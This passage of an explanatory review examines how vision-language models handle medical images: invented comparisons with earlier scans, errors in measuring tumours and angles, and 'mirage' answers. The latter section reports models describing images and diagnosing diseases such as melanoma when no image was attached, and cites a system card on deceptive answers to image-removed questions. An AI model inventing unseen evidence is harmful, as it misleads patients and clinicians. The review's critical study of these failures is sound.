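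This formula can also make the model less likely to write the correct sentences in the original report. The team therefore tried one version that gave half weight to sentences the two reports shared and another that gave them no weight. In the table of results, the first two columns of figures come from a keyword search of reports on 1,383 exams, and the last two come from a review of 33 exams by a radiologist or a radiology resident.

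| Further training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | Reports with a comparison (expert review) | Reports with a major error (expert review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 33% | 64% |
| Ordinary training on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 45% | 61% |
| Preference, shared sentences at full weight | 0.42 | 27.4% | 24% | 64% |
| Preference, shared sentences at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 18% | 85% |
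| Preference, shared sentences ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 18% | 70% |

The version with the fewest invented comparisons had the most major errors (those likely to affect the patient's care). The share of reports with major errors rose from 64% to 85%, but that is only seven more reports (from 21 to 28 of 33), so the rise could be partly chance. However, RadGraph-F1, an automatic measure of clinical accuracy, also fell on the full test set, from 0.20 to 0.17, a statistically significant drop. The other two preference-trained versions lost little or no accuracy.

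Most of the reports had a major error even before the further training. Suppressing invented comparisons removes one kind of false statement but doesn't make the model better at reading the X-ray.

Ordinary training on the edited reports did not help, which seems to conflict with the success of filtering in RadTex. The results probably differ because GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons, and the model had already learned to make them. Quigley and colleagues removed every sentence in which their program detected a comparison and retrained their model from scratch.

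The keyword search also counted some comparisons that weren't there. Its list of 43 word fragments included "lower", which matches "left lower lobe". On the reports the experts reviewed, it found an average of 0.76 lines with a comparison per report, while the experts found 0.63. When the original report listed earlier exams the radiologist had consulted, the prompt included that list, so the model sometimes had evidence that an earlier exam existed but no information about what it showed.

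### Supplying the missing context

Developers can also leave the comparisons in the training reports and supply the earlier scans that the comparisons refer to. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained two versions of MedGemma-4B, a small medical VLM from Google. The first version received one X-ray for each report. The second also received other views, the reason for the exam, the imaging technique and, where available, up to two earlier exams with their reports. The second version could therefore learn that comparisons belong in reports on patients with earlier exams.

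The team then tested both versions without any of this context and searched the reports for 33 terms such as "new", "stable" and "worsening". They tested the findings section of a radiology report, which describes what the image shows, separately from the impression section, which summarises what it means.

| Part of the report | Reports tested | With a comparison, trained without context | With a comparison, trained with context |
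|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 2,668 | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression | 3,955 | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The reduction came with little loss of accuracy. On a 100-point scale for clinical content, the score for findings in the main test set rose from 40.2 to 40.6, and the score for impressions fell from 52.7 to 51.6. When the second version also received the context during testing, it scored 43.4 for findings and 57.1 for impressions, so the extra information also improved accuracy.

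Still, about a quarter of the second version's impressions contained a term that implied an unseen exam. Some of these matches may not refer to an earlier exam, since "new" and "recent" have other uses. Each team used its own word list, so the rates from the different studies can't show whether models improved between 2023 and 2025 (the rates were 43.0% for RadTex, 51.6% for the model that Banerjee and colleagues started with, and 22.9% and 43.8% here).

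None of these counts measure how well a model uses an earlier exam when it receives one. In that case "worsened" may be correct, and a keyword search can't separate correct uses from incorrect ones. Researchers again need reference labels, with all their problems.

### Misreading a real comparison

In *CheXTemporal*, Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026) had physicians with radiology training compare pairs of chest X-rays from the same patient without seeing the original reports. The physicians considered one finding at a time, such as an effusion, and labeled it new, worse, stable, improved or resolved. The dataset has 1,497 such cases. In 258 of them, the finding needed more than one label because it had changed differently in different places. For example, an effusion might have worsened on the right and newly appeared on the left, and a model that reports only "worse" would omit the new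 effusion.

The team tested five existing models that match images to phrases and don't write reports. All five were poor at recognising that nothing had changed. The best overall, BioViL-T from 2023, labelled only 111 of the 1,239 single-label cases "stable", although 509 were stable. Its F1 score for that label was 0.145, which means about 45 of those 111 labels were correct. It therefore labelled about 464 of the 509 stable cases, or 91%, as changed.

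Training on comparisons reduced this error. Prakash and colleagues trained a new model, Prog-JEPA, on about 246,000 examples that another AI model had labelled from pairs of radiology reports. Its F1 score for "stable" was 0.61. It chose the right label in 48.1% of the single-label cases, modestly better than the 41.1% it would have got by always answering "stable".

But radiologists often disagree on these labels too. When a second radiologist independently labelled 305 of the single-label cases, the two chose the same label 54.8% of the time. In 78% of the disagreements across the wider set of 415 cases, one radiologist saw a change and the other saw none. A model scored against one radiologist's labels may therefore be unable to do much better than 55%, and another radiologist would also report some of the changes it "invents".

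Radiologists agree much more on whether some findings are present than on whether they have changed. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected interpretations of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. Their agreement on whether a patient had an effusion was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The agreement on change in CheXTemporal was 0.34 on a similar scale. A model can therefore look reliable on single X-rays and still be unreliable about change. A claim that a lesion has grown also depends on how accurately the model measures its size, which is a separate problem.

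### Reversing the order of the scans

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether models read the direction of change from the images. They showed the models series of two or more X-rays from the same patient in the true order, in reverse and in random order, with 100 cases for each order. A model that compares the scans should do about equally well in either direction, as with swapping the dates of satellite images. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model described the course of the illness correctly.

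| Model | True order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 59 | 43 | 24 |
| CheXthought-VLM | 95 | 80 | 87 |

MedGemma 1.5 lost 35 points when the order was reversed, far more than chance could explain. It may have relied partly on how illnesses usually develop, much as models rely on dogs usually having four legs.

Another possible explanation is that many of MedGemma's failures were reports that left out the comparison rather than getting its direction wrong. MedGemma mentioned a comparison in only 42% of its responses, which is also its average accuracy across the three orders. The difference matters to doctors because a missing comparison is easier to notice than a false one.

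CheXthought-VLM is a version of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B that Sharma and colleagues trained on the radiologists' spoken reasoning and on the parts of the image they marked as they spoke. Its results show that a fairly small model can follow the images whether the series is in its original order or reversed. Its training and test X-rays were different images but came from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. The test covered only these two models, so it doesn't show how large general-purpose models respond to a reversed series.

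### Combining readings from several visits

Patients in hospital often have many X-rays, and a doctor may need to know when a problem first appeared or whether it came back. *MI-CXR* (Cho, Han and Do, 2026) tested vision-language models on this with 5,311 questions about series of five visits, using labels drawn from radiologists' reports. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. Some questions ask when a finding appeared or disappeared. Others ask which statement about a change between two visits is true, or which summary fits the whole series. The typical gap between visits was less than two days, so many of the changes may have been small.

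The team tested 14 models available by January 2026. The models scored 29.3% on average, and two scored below 22.8%, the score a program would get by always choosing option D. D was the correct answer slightly more often than the other options.

The table shows results for six of the models. The last column comes from a separate set of 400 questions that named the two visits to compare and asked about only one finding.

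| Model | When did one finding appear or disappear? | Which statement about a change is true? | All main questions | Visits named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.8 | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 24.6 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 31.5 | 60.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 29.8 | 57.1 | 41.8 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 21.5 | 42.9 | 29.9 | 70.5 |
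| Lingshu-32B | 22.1 | 16.7 | 24.7 | 70.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 29.3 | 61.5 |

InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 overall, but their order is uncertain because weighting the published scores by the number of questions of each type gives about 40% for GPT-5.2 and 38% for InternVL. Medical training gave no consistent advantage. MedGemma-27B and Lingshu-32B both scored below GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

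Naming the visits raised the average from 33.1% to 61.5%. Part of this gain may come from the answer options. In Cho and colleagues' sample question, one option describes an effusion as resolved, while three others describe it as new, larger or clearly progressing. A model could choose the odd one out without using the X-rays. Repeating the test without the images would show how much this matters.

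Cho and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in reasoning about time, not in reading the images. The scores alone don't establish this, because small reading errors add up. GPT-5.2 was right 76.5% of the time when the question named the visits. The harder questions typically offer four statements, each about a different pair of visits, and a fifth option that none is true. If GPT-5.2 judged each statement correctly 76.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would judge all four correctly only

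0.765⁴ ≈ 34%

of the time. It could still sometimes choose the right option after misjudging one of the others, so its actual score of 43.8% is roughly what misreadings alone might produce.

A second experiment gives better evidence for their conclusion. The team first had each model describe the changes between every pair of consecutive visits, then had it answer the question using only those descriptions. This improved results across the models they could test this way, which suggests the models could read more from the images than they used when answering directly. Adding a worked example to the prompt slightly lowered the scores of the three models tested.

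In the written descriptions, a model also sometimes read every change correctly but still gave the wrong answer. In one case, the model wrote that a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) appeared between the second and third visits, persisted at the fourth and was gone by the fifth. When asked when it first appeared, the model chose the interval between the third and fourth visits. In another case, the model correctly described an effusion on the right side shrinking and disappearing while one on the left grew, but then chose a summary in which the effusion on the right steadily increased.

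Better scans would not have prevented either error, because the model had already described the scans correctly. A doctor who saw only the final answer could not tell such an error from a misreading of the scans. A doctor who also had the descriptions could find the error by checking the answer against them, without reopening the X-rays.

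## Measuring tumours, distances and angles in medical scans

Reporting that a tumour has grown requires two measurements, and a model can get either one wrong. In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested how well VLMs measure tumours, distances and angles in single images from medical scans. They first posted the study in November 2025 and later added models from 2026.

### True sizes, prompts and scores

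The benchmark combines 22 public collections of X-rays and CT, MRI, PET and ultrasound scans. Yao and colleagues used only image types whose files record the physical size of a pixel, which they needed to calculate true sizes.

The original collections supply segmentation masks for tumours and other lesions. A program takes one slice of the scan, fits an ellipse to the lesion's mask and records the lengths of the long and short axes in millimetres. True distances and angles come from landmarks that people marked on the images, such as points on the skull.

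Every measurement question gives the image size in pixels and the size of one pixel in millimetres. Models resize images differently, which changes how much of the body one pixel covers, so the team adjusted the stated pixel size to match the image each model processed.

The prompt also sets out the steps. For a lesion, the model first gives the two ends of the long axis, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), as fractions of the image's width and height. If the image is W by H pixels and each pixel is w by h millimetres, then

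length = √( [(x₂ − x₁) × W × w]² + [(y₂ − y₁) × H × h]² )

Suppose the image is 512 by 512 pixels, each pixel is 0.8 mm wide and high, and the ends of the long axis are at (0.40, 0.50) and (0.52, 0.50). The length is 0.12 × 512 × 0.8, or about 49 mm. The model then does the same for the short axis.

A program extracts the numbers from each reply, and then a language model looks for answers that the program missed because of their format. This second step recovers many answers from some models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, stated a lesion size in 99.9% of its replies but used the requested format in only 16.4%.

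Mean relative error includes only the questions a model answered, but a missing answer counts as a failure in the share of answers within 10% of the true value.

### Lesion sizes

The table shows results for nine of the 18 models on about 2,000 lesions. MedVision-V0 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Yao and colleagues trained on other images from the same collections. The other 17 models had no such training.

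| Model | Mean error (mm) | Mean relative error | Within 10% | Gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVision-V0 (7B) | 10.5 | 26.0% | 23.5% | 100% |
| Gemma4-31B | 21.7 | 72.6% | 16.8% | 98.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.4 | 107.3% | 4.1% | 92.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 32.7 | 108.1% | 5.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 53.2 | 140.6% | 6.2% | 94.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 523 | 1,905% | 0.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,897 | 7,681% | 0.7% | 95.4% |
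| InternVL3-38B | 8,607 | 25,285% | 0.2% | 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 1,109,533 | 3,733,527% | 0.1% | 90.9% |

A program that always printed "0 mm" would have a mean relative error of 100%. Gemma4 was the only untrained model with a lower error.

The average relative error can reach thousands of percent because an estimate can be at most 100% too small but any amount too large. Suppose a model is off by 20% on 999 of 1,000 lesions and gives a length 1,000 times the true one for the last. That one answer raises the average from 20% to about 120%. MedGemma-4B's average error of more than a kilometre probably comes mostly from a few enormous answers.

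The share of estimates within 10% of the true value doesn't depend on how wrong the other estimates are. MedGemma-4B and InternVL3 almost never came that close, so outliers were not the only problem. For kidney tumours, InternVL3's median estimate of the long axis was 5,590 mm, and a few absurd answers could not have moved it that far from the true median of 38 mm.

Yao and colleagues write that such models give implausible sizes regardless of the image, which would mean the sizes are made up. But a scaling error could also produce implausible sizes. If a model puts pixel positions into a formula that expects fractions of the image size, its lengths in a 512-pixel image will be 512 times too large, even if it has located the ends of the tumour correctly.

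### Distances and angles

The models did better on distances between landmarks, which the team tested with 1,100 questions about skull X-rays and fetal brain MRI scans. The 960 angle questions used only the skull X-rays.

| Model | Distance: mean relative error | Distance: within 10% | Angle: mean error | Angle: mean relative error | Angle: within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVision-V0 (7B) | 6.4% | 81.4% | 4.7° | 52% | 52.0% |
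| MiniMax-M3 | 30.4% | 22.0% | 17.9° | 477% | 8.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 37.9% | 10.8% | 23.9° | 428% | 11.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 41.5% | 14.2% | 19.7° | 323% | 20.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 6,607% | 13.3% | 36.3° | 702% | 6.7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 62,192% | 8.0% | 30.3° | 617% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71,735% | 6.3% | 41.2° | 258% | 1.0% |

Gemma3's mean relative error on distances was 174 times Gemma4's, but the averages alone don't show that Gemma3's answers were more often within 10% of the correct distance.

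Relative error is a poor measure for angles because some true angles are small. An error of 4.7 degrees is 6% of an 80-degree angle but more than 100% of a 4-degree one. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the lowest mean relative error of any untrained model, although its answers were off by 41 degrees on average and almost never within 10% of the true angle.

InternVL3's results seem to support the idea that it made mistakes of scale, which would stretch every length by the same factor and leave angles unchanged. Its distance estimates were hundreds of times too long on average, but it estimated about as many angles to within 10% as the best untrained model.

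However, InternVL3 could have got those angles right without measuring anything. The questions cover eight angles on each of 120 X-rays. Two of the eight describe the positions of the upper and lower jaw, and their textbook averages are 82 and 80 degrees. If most patients are within 8 degrees of these averages, a program that always gave the averages for those two angles would get nearly a quarter of all the angle questions within 10%, more than any untrained model did. When Yao and colleagues checked whether InternVL3's answers separated patients with forward, normal and backward jaw positions, the model did no better than chance.

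### Locating the lesion or calculating its size

A model can get a lesion's length wrong by misplacing the lesion's ends or by miscalculating the distance between them. Yao and colleagues measured these two errors separately for MedVision-V0. They measured the position error as the distance between the predicted and true points, divided by the length of the image's diagonal. For the arithmetic error, they ran the formula in Python on the model's predicted points and compared the result with the model's answer. They then trained a second version of the model that could use a program for the calculation.

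| Measurement | Position error | Arithmetic error | Final error | Final error with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion size | 6.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 26.3% |
| Distance | 1.5% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Angle | 1.6% | 25.9% | 52.1% | 47.4% |

The calculator removed all arithmetic error but left the errors in lesion size and distance almost unchanged. Even for angles, where the model's arithmetic was poor, the final error fell by only about a tenth. This is good evidence that locating the right points was the main problem for the trained model. It may not be the main problem for untrained models, some of which may make much larger calculation errors.

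In a slice showing 400 by 400 mm of the body, a position error of 6% of the diagonal is 34 mm, nearly the length of the median kidney tumour. MedVision-V0 was also poor at drawing boxes around tumours and lesions. Only 41% of its boxes overlapped the correct box by more than half of the two boxes' combined area.

The model could therefore have got some sizes roughly right while locating the tumour in the wrong place, perhaps because it had learned how large such tumours usually are. Comparing it with a program that always gives the typical size for each kind of tumour would show how much of its accuracy such learning explains.

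Yao and colleagues also measured lesions with BiomedParse, a specialised segmentation model, by fitting ellipses to its masks. They conclude that MedVision-V0 is substantially better, citing BiomedParse's mean relative error of 52.4%. But BiomedParse was within 10% of the reference measurement for 36.4% of lesions, compared with 23.5% for MedVision-V0, even though BiomedParse gave no answer for a third of them. When it did answer, it was within 10% more than half the time. Users can also check the mask, as with the satellite images.

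### What training changed

Yao and colleagues trained MedVision-V0 on 121,000 examples, of which only 5,500 were about lesion size. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions containing the correct points and calculations, which cut its mean relative error on lesion size from 7,681% to 28.6%.

Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 26.0%. In this stage, the model produced its own solutions and received a reward for each:

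reward = format score + (score for the steps × score for the answer)

Multiplying the two scores is meant to stop the model from earning full credit for a good number reached by bad reasoning, but the penalty for misplacing the axes is small. Each score is e⁻ᵉʳʳᵒʳ, and the step score averages two steps for locating the axes and two for calculating their lengths. If the lengths are right but the points are off by 6% of the diagonal, the step score falls by only about 3%.

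The same imitation training reduced Gemma4's error from 72.6% to 28.1%, but the share of its answers within 10% rose only from 16.8% to 25.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making bad answers less extreme.

MedVision-V0's accuracy also depended on the type of lesion. Its mean relative error was 13% for one type of brain tumour on MRI and 33% for liver tumours on CT. All its training slices were horizontal cross-sections of the body. On slices cut in other directions, the error rose to 36.4%, and only 8.1% of answers were within 10%. For lesion types it had not trained on, the error was 34.7%.

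### When an error changes the stage

A measurement error matters most when it changes a medical decision. Doctors stage kidney tumours that have not spread beyond the kidney by size, with limits at 40, 70 and 100 mm. Yao and colleagues converted each predicted and true length into one of the four stages and compared them using weighted kappa, a version of the kappa coefficient in which large mistakes count for more:

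weight = (difference in stages)² / 9

An answer one stage off has a weight of 1/9, and an answer three stages off has a weight of 1.

Gemma4 scored highest among the untrained models, at 0.361, which researchers conventionally call "fair" agreement. InternVL3 put 99.1% of tumours in the highest stage, although only 6.8% belonged there. MedVision-V0 scored 0.726, or "substantial" agreement. Its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.43 to 0.86) because many of the slices come from the same patients.

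The label "substantial" is also generous, since MedVision-V0 assigned the wrong stage to 34% of the slices. It scored only 0.33 and 0.44 on the two jaw angles. Just one untrained model, LLaVA-OneVision, did better than chance on either angle.

### Apparent growth in an unchanged tumour

Cancer trials usually judge growth by RECIST, a set of rules for measuring how tumours respond to treatment. Radiologists choose up to five lesions and add their diameters. According to EORTC's *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, the cancer has progressed if the total rises by at least 20% and at least 5 mm, or if a new lesion appears. A fall of at least 30% in the total is a partial response.

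Suppose a patient has one 50 mm lesion that does not change between two scans. A model with MedVision-V0's average error could measure it as 37 mm on the first scan (26% too low) and 63 mm on the second (26% too high). The lesion would appear to grow by 70%, and the patient might stop a treatment that was working. If the errors came in the opposite order, the lesion would appear to shrink by 41%, and an ineffective treatment would look successful.

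If e₁ and e₂ are the relative errors of the two readings, with a minus sign for readings that are too low, the apparent growth of an unchanged lesion is

(1 + e₂) / (1 + e₁) − 1

If both readings are 26% low, the apparent growth is zero. If the errors are equal in size but opposite in direction, each must be below about 9% to keep the apparent growth under 20%. So two answers that MedVision counts as within 10% could still produce a false progression.

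If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with an average size of 26% and are independent between scans, an unchanged lesion would appear to grow by at least 20% about a third of the time. The true rate could be lower, because a model may repeat the same mistake on the same lesion. Measuring several lesions would also lower the rate, since some of their errors would cancel out.

Repeated scans make false progression more likely. EORTC's *The guidelines* specifies that RECIST compares each new total with the smallest one so far. One reading that is far too low can therefore affect every later comparison.

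### How much radiologists differ

Radiologists' measurements also vary. In *Intra- and inter-observer variability in measurement of target lesions* (Muenzel, Engels and colleagues, 2012), four readers measured lesions in 20 patients, and the median differences between readers ranged from 4% to 11%, according to *Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)* (Smesseim, Bucho and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies. In another study in the review, 30 patients had two CT scans within 15 minutes. Most measurements (84%) changed by no more than 10%, but a few increased enough to count as progression.

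Some studies found larger differences. *Response assessment in metastatic melanoma treated with ipilimumab and bevacizumab* reports that 95% of the differences between two readers' totals should lie between −27.1% and 26.7%. MedVision-V0's error of 26% is an average, so it should be compared with the average difference between the readers, which was about 11% if the differences follow a normal distribution. Under the same assumption, one reader's total would exceed the other's by 20% or more about 7% of the time.

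Radiologists can also disagree because they choose different lesions. Smesseim and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which two readers agreed on the response in 19 of the 25 patients for whom they had chosen the same lesions, but in only 3 of the 16 for whom they had not. MedVision doesn't test this choice because every question specifies the lesion to measure.

### Results for closed models

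Yao and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results don't show how well GPT, Claude or Gemini models measure lesions. Two studies from 2026 tested whether closed models could find and outline structures in scans, which a model would have to do before measuring them.

*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, May 2026) gave ten models control of a radiology viewer and asked them to outline abnormalities in chest CT scans. Each outline was scored by its overlap with one agreed by radiologists. GPT-5.4 averaged 3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 25%. When a simulated detector supplied the location, the ten models scored 69–100%. This shows that the models could operate the software, but most could hardly find the abnormalities on their own.

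Newer models did much better with a specialised tool. Isensee, Harsy and colleagues (*nnInteractive Agent*, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with a segmentation program that turns a line drawn on one slice into a 3D mask. The models chose where to draw, inspected the result and corrected it. Given only the names of the structures, they achieved average Dice scores of 0.81 and 0.84. Dice is the F1 score of a mask, and 1 is a perfect match. Giving the models each structure's location raised both scores only to about 0.85, so locating the structures was no longer the main difficulty.

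This doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem, because the two studies also used different tools and targets. Isensee and colleagues tested models on only 14 images, with 51 targets ranging from tumours to foot bones and an ant's brain. The models still did badly on thin structures, scoring at most 0.34 on an optic nerve.

A Dice score also doesn't translate directly into an error in millimetres. If a mask has the right shape and centre but is too small in every direction, a score of 0.84 means its diameter is about 10% too short. If the mask instead wrongly extends along a blood vessel, the error in the longest diameter could be much larger for the same score.

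The evidence on how well closed models measure angles comes mainly from scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Doctors measure it by the Cobb angle, the angle between the most tilted vertebrae at either end of the curve. *From Algorithms to Clinics*, a 2026 review, reports that human readers typically differ by 3–5 degrees and describes a specialised model with an average error of 2.15 degrees. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, another 2026 review, describes a test of four general-purpose models on 122 X-rays, in which all four models' errors exceeded the accepted tolerance.

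*Clinical Failure of General-Purpose AI in Photographic Scoliosis Assessment*, published in July 2025, tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 2 on ordinary photographs of 97 adolescents. ChatGPT overestimated curves in the upper back by 10.7 degrees on average, with 95% limits from 21 degrees too low to 43 degrees too high. It also diagnosed scoliosis in all 23 adolescents who did not have it. The photographs did not show the vertebrae that define the angle, so they could not support an exact figure in degrees.

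## Answering image questions when no image was supplied

ChatGPT gave angles for spines whose vertebrae were not visible in the photographs. Removing the image entirely is a more extreme test, because every visual detail in the answer is then a fabrication. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions (ten in each of 20 categories), such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions without images to models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, every model answered more than 60% of the questions as if it had an image.

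The team calls such an answer a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro replied that there were "ninety-eight people in the image" when asked to estimate the size of a crowd. Asked about a satellite view, it described Central America, with Lake Nicaragua and scattered white cloud. Models also invented different things in reply to the same question. When asked which celestial object the image showed, one model described Mars, another Saturn and a third the Moon.

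GPT-5 graded the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. It did not check whether the reply described anything visual, so a refusal on other grounds could count as a mirage. A reply that invented a scene but hedged about one detail could go uncounted. The first error would raise the number of mirages and the second would lower it, and the study doesn't report how often GPT-5's grades matched a person's.

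The rate also depends on the prompt. When the team added a common instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages for 90–100% of the questions. The models were more likely to report that the image was missing in the companies' chat apps than through developer interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this difference. That line is false, so the resulting mirages were partly due to misinformation from the user. The same thing can happen by accident if an upload fails and the software still reports an attachment.

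OpenAI had already tested its own models this way, by removing the images from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 gave deceptive answers to 87% of the questions, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so for 9%. While training GPT-5, OpenAI had removed images and other inputs from some tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. The 9% doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because the two tests used different questions, prompts and graders. The drop from 87% to 9% shows that training can greatly reduce the behaviour on at least one kind of question.

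### Diagnoses from scans that did not exist

Asadi and colleagues tested which illnesses a model invents by asking Gemini 3 Pro for a "final diagnosis" without attaching an image. They asked about a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them. Frequent answers included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

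The team describes this as a bias towards disease. The prompt's wording probably contributed, because it referred to "my" scan and asked for a diagnosis, and people who send such a request are more likely than average to be ill. The prompt also said that one image was attached. The experiment covered one model and did not measure how often the same prompt leads to these diagnoses when a real, healthy scan is attached. Whatever the cause, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

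### How much of a benchmark score needs the image

Asadi and colleagues next ran six established benchmarks with the images removed. Two cover university subjects, one of them through lecture-style videos, and a third covers videos of many kinds. The other three cover radiology, microscopy and medical cases. The team tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and calculated

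mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

These scores include lucky guesses. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with the images could keep 71% of that by tossing a coin (50/70). A fairer measure subtracts the chance level c from both accuracies:

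share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For three models and three benchmarks, the study gives the counts needed for this calculation. Chance is 20% on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases), which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro (university subjects), which has four. Figures in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
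|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
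| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

All nine accuracies without images are still far above chance, even on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

However, the counts contradict one of the paper's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from a different run, since the team found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised this model's accuracy without images.

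A correct answer without the image can have several causes. The text may contain enough information, as when a medical case describes the symptoms of a familiar disease. Of the causes listed here, only this one would also help a doctor with a real patient. The wrong options may be implausible, or the correct one may follow a pattern, like the middle values in Danish and colleagues' satellite counting questions. The question and its answer may also have been in the model's training data.

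Most of the prompts in this part of the study told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that noticed the missing image would still have had to choose an option. The results therefore don't measure how readily models invent images. An earlier paper, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), also found that models kept high accuracy on medical benchmarks after researchers removed the images.

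### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

In the third experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA's private test questions, the model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions.

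The comparison was unequal because the small model had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions with their answers and the radiologists had not. The model would be useless for reading X-rays. ReXVQA's questions contain enough patterns for a model to score above radiologists without an X-ray, so a high score on the benchmark doesn't show that a model can read one. The small model also wrote explanations that cited visual findings, and the team could not tell some of these explanations apart from the benchmark's own. A plausible description of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that the model used the image.

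An ordinary test without images can miss such patterns, because a model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark may not have learned them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to find them before a benchmark's release. The designer divides the test questions into several parts, trains a model on the text and answers of all but one part, and tests it on the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score for how predictable its answer is from the text. The model can't have memorised the left-out answers during this training, so correct answers suggest patterns that the questions share.

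### Being told to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the images and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image without telling the model. In the untold condition, GPT-5.1 received the usual prompt, which referred to an image that wasn't there. In the guessing condition, the prompt added that "the image has been removed" and asked for a best guess and a reason.

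GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without that instruction in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2, a split that would be very unlikely by chance. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will therefore fail to identify some questions that it can answer from the text when it behaves as usual.

Asadi and colleagues propose that the model reasons cautiously from the information in the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns learned from similar questions when it behaves as if an image exists. This is possible, but they tested only one model and examined only its answers. The warning could also have lowered accuracy by making the model reason less or decline to choose an option. A better control would add an instruction that matches the warning's length and also asks for a reason, but doesn't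 mention the missing image. The team acknowledges that it has not identified the mechanism and calls for experiments on the models' internals.

### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
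3. Test the models on the remaining questions with images.

An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to remove, but the team did not use it here. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, first on the full benchmark and then on the cleaned one.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
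| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
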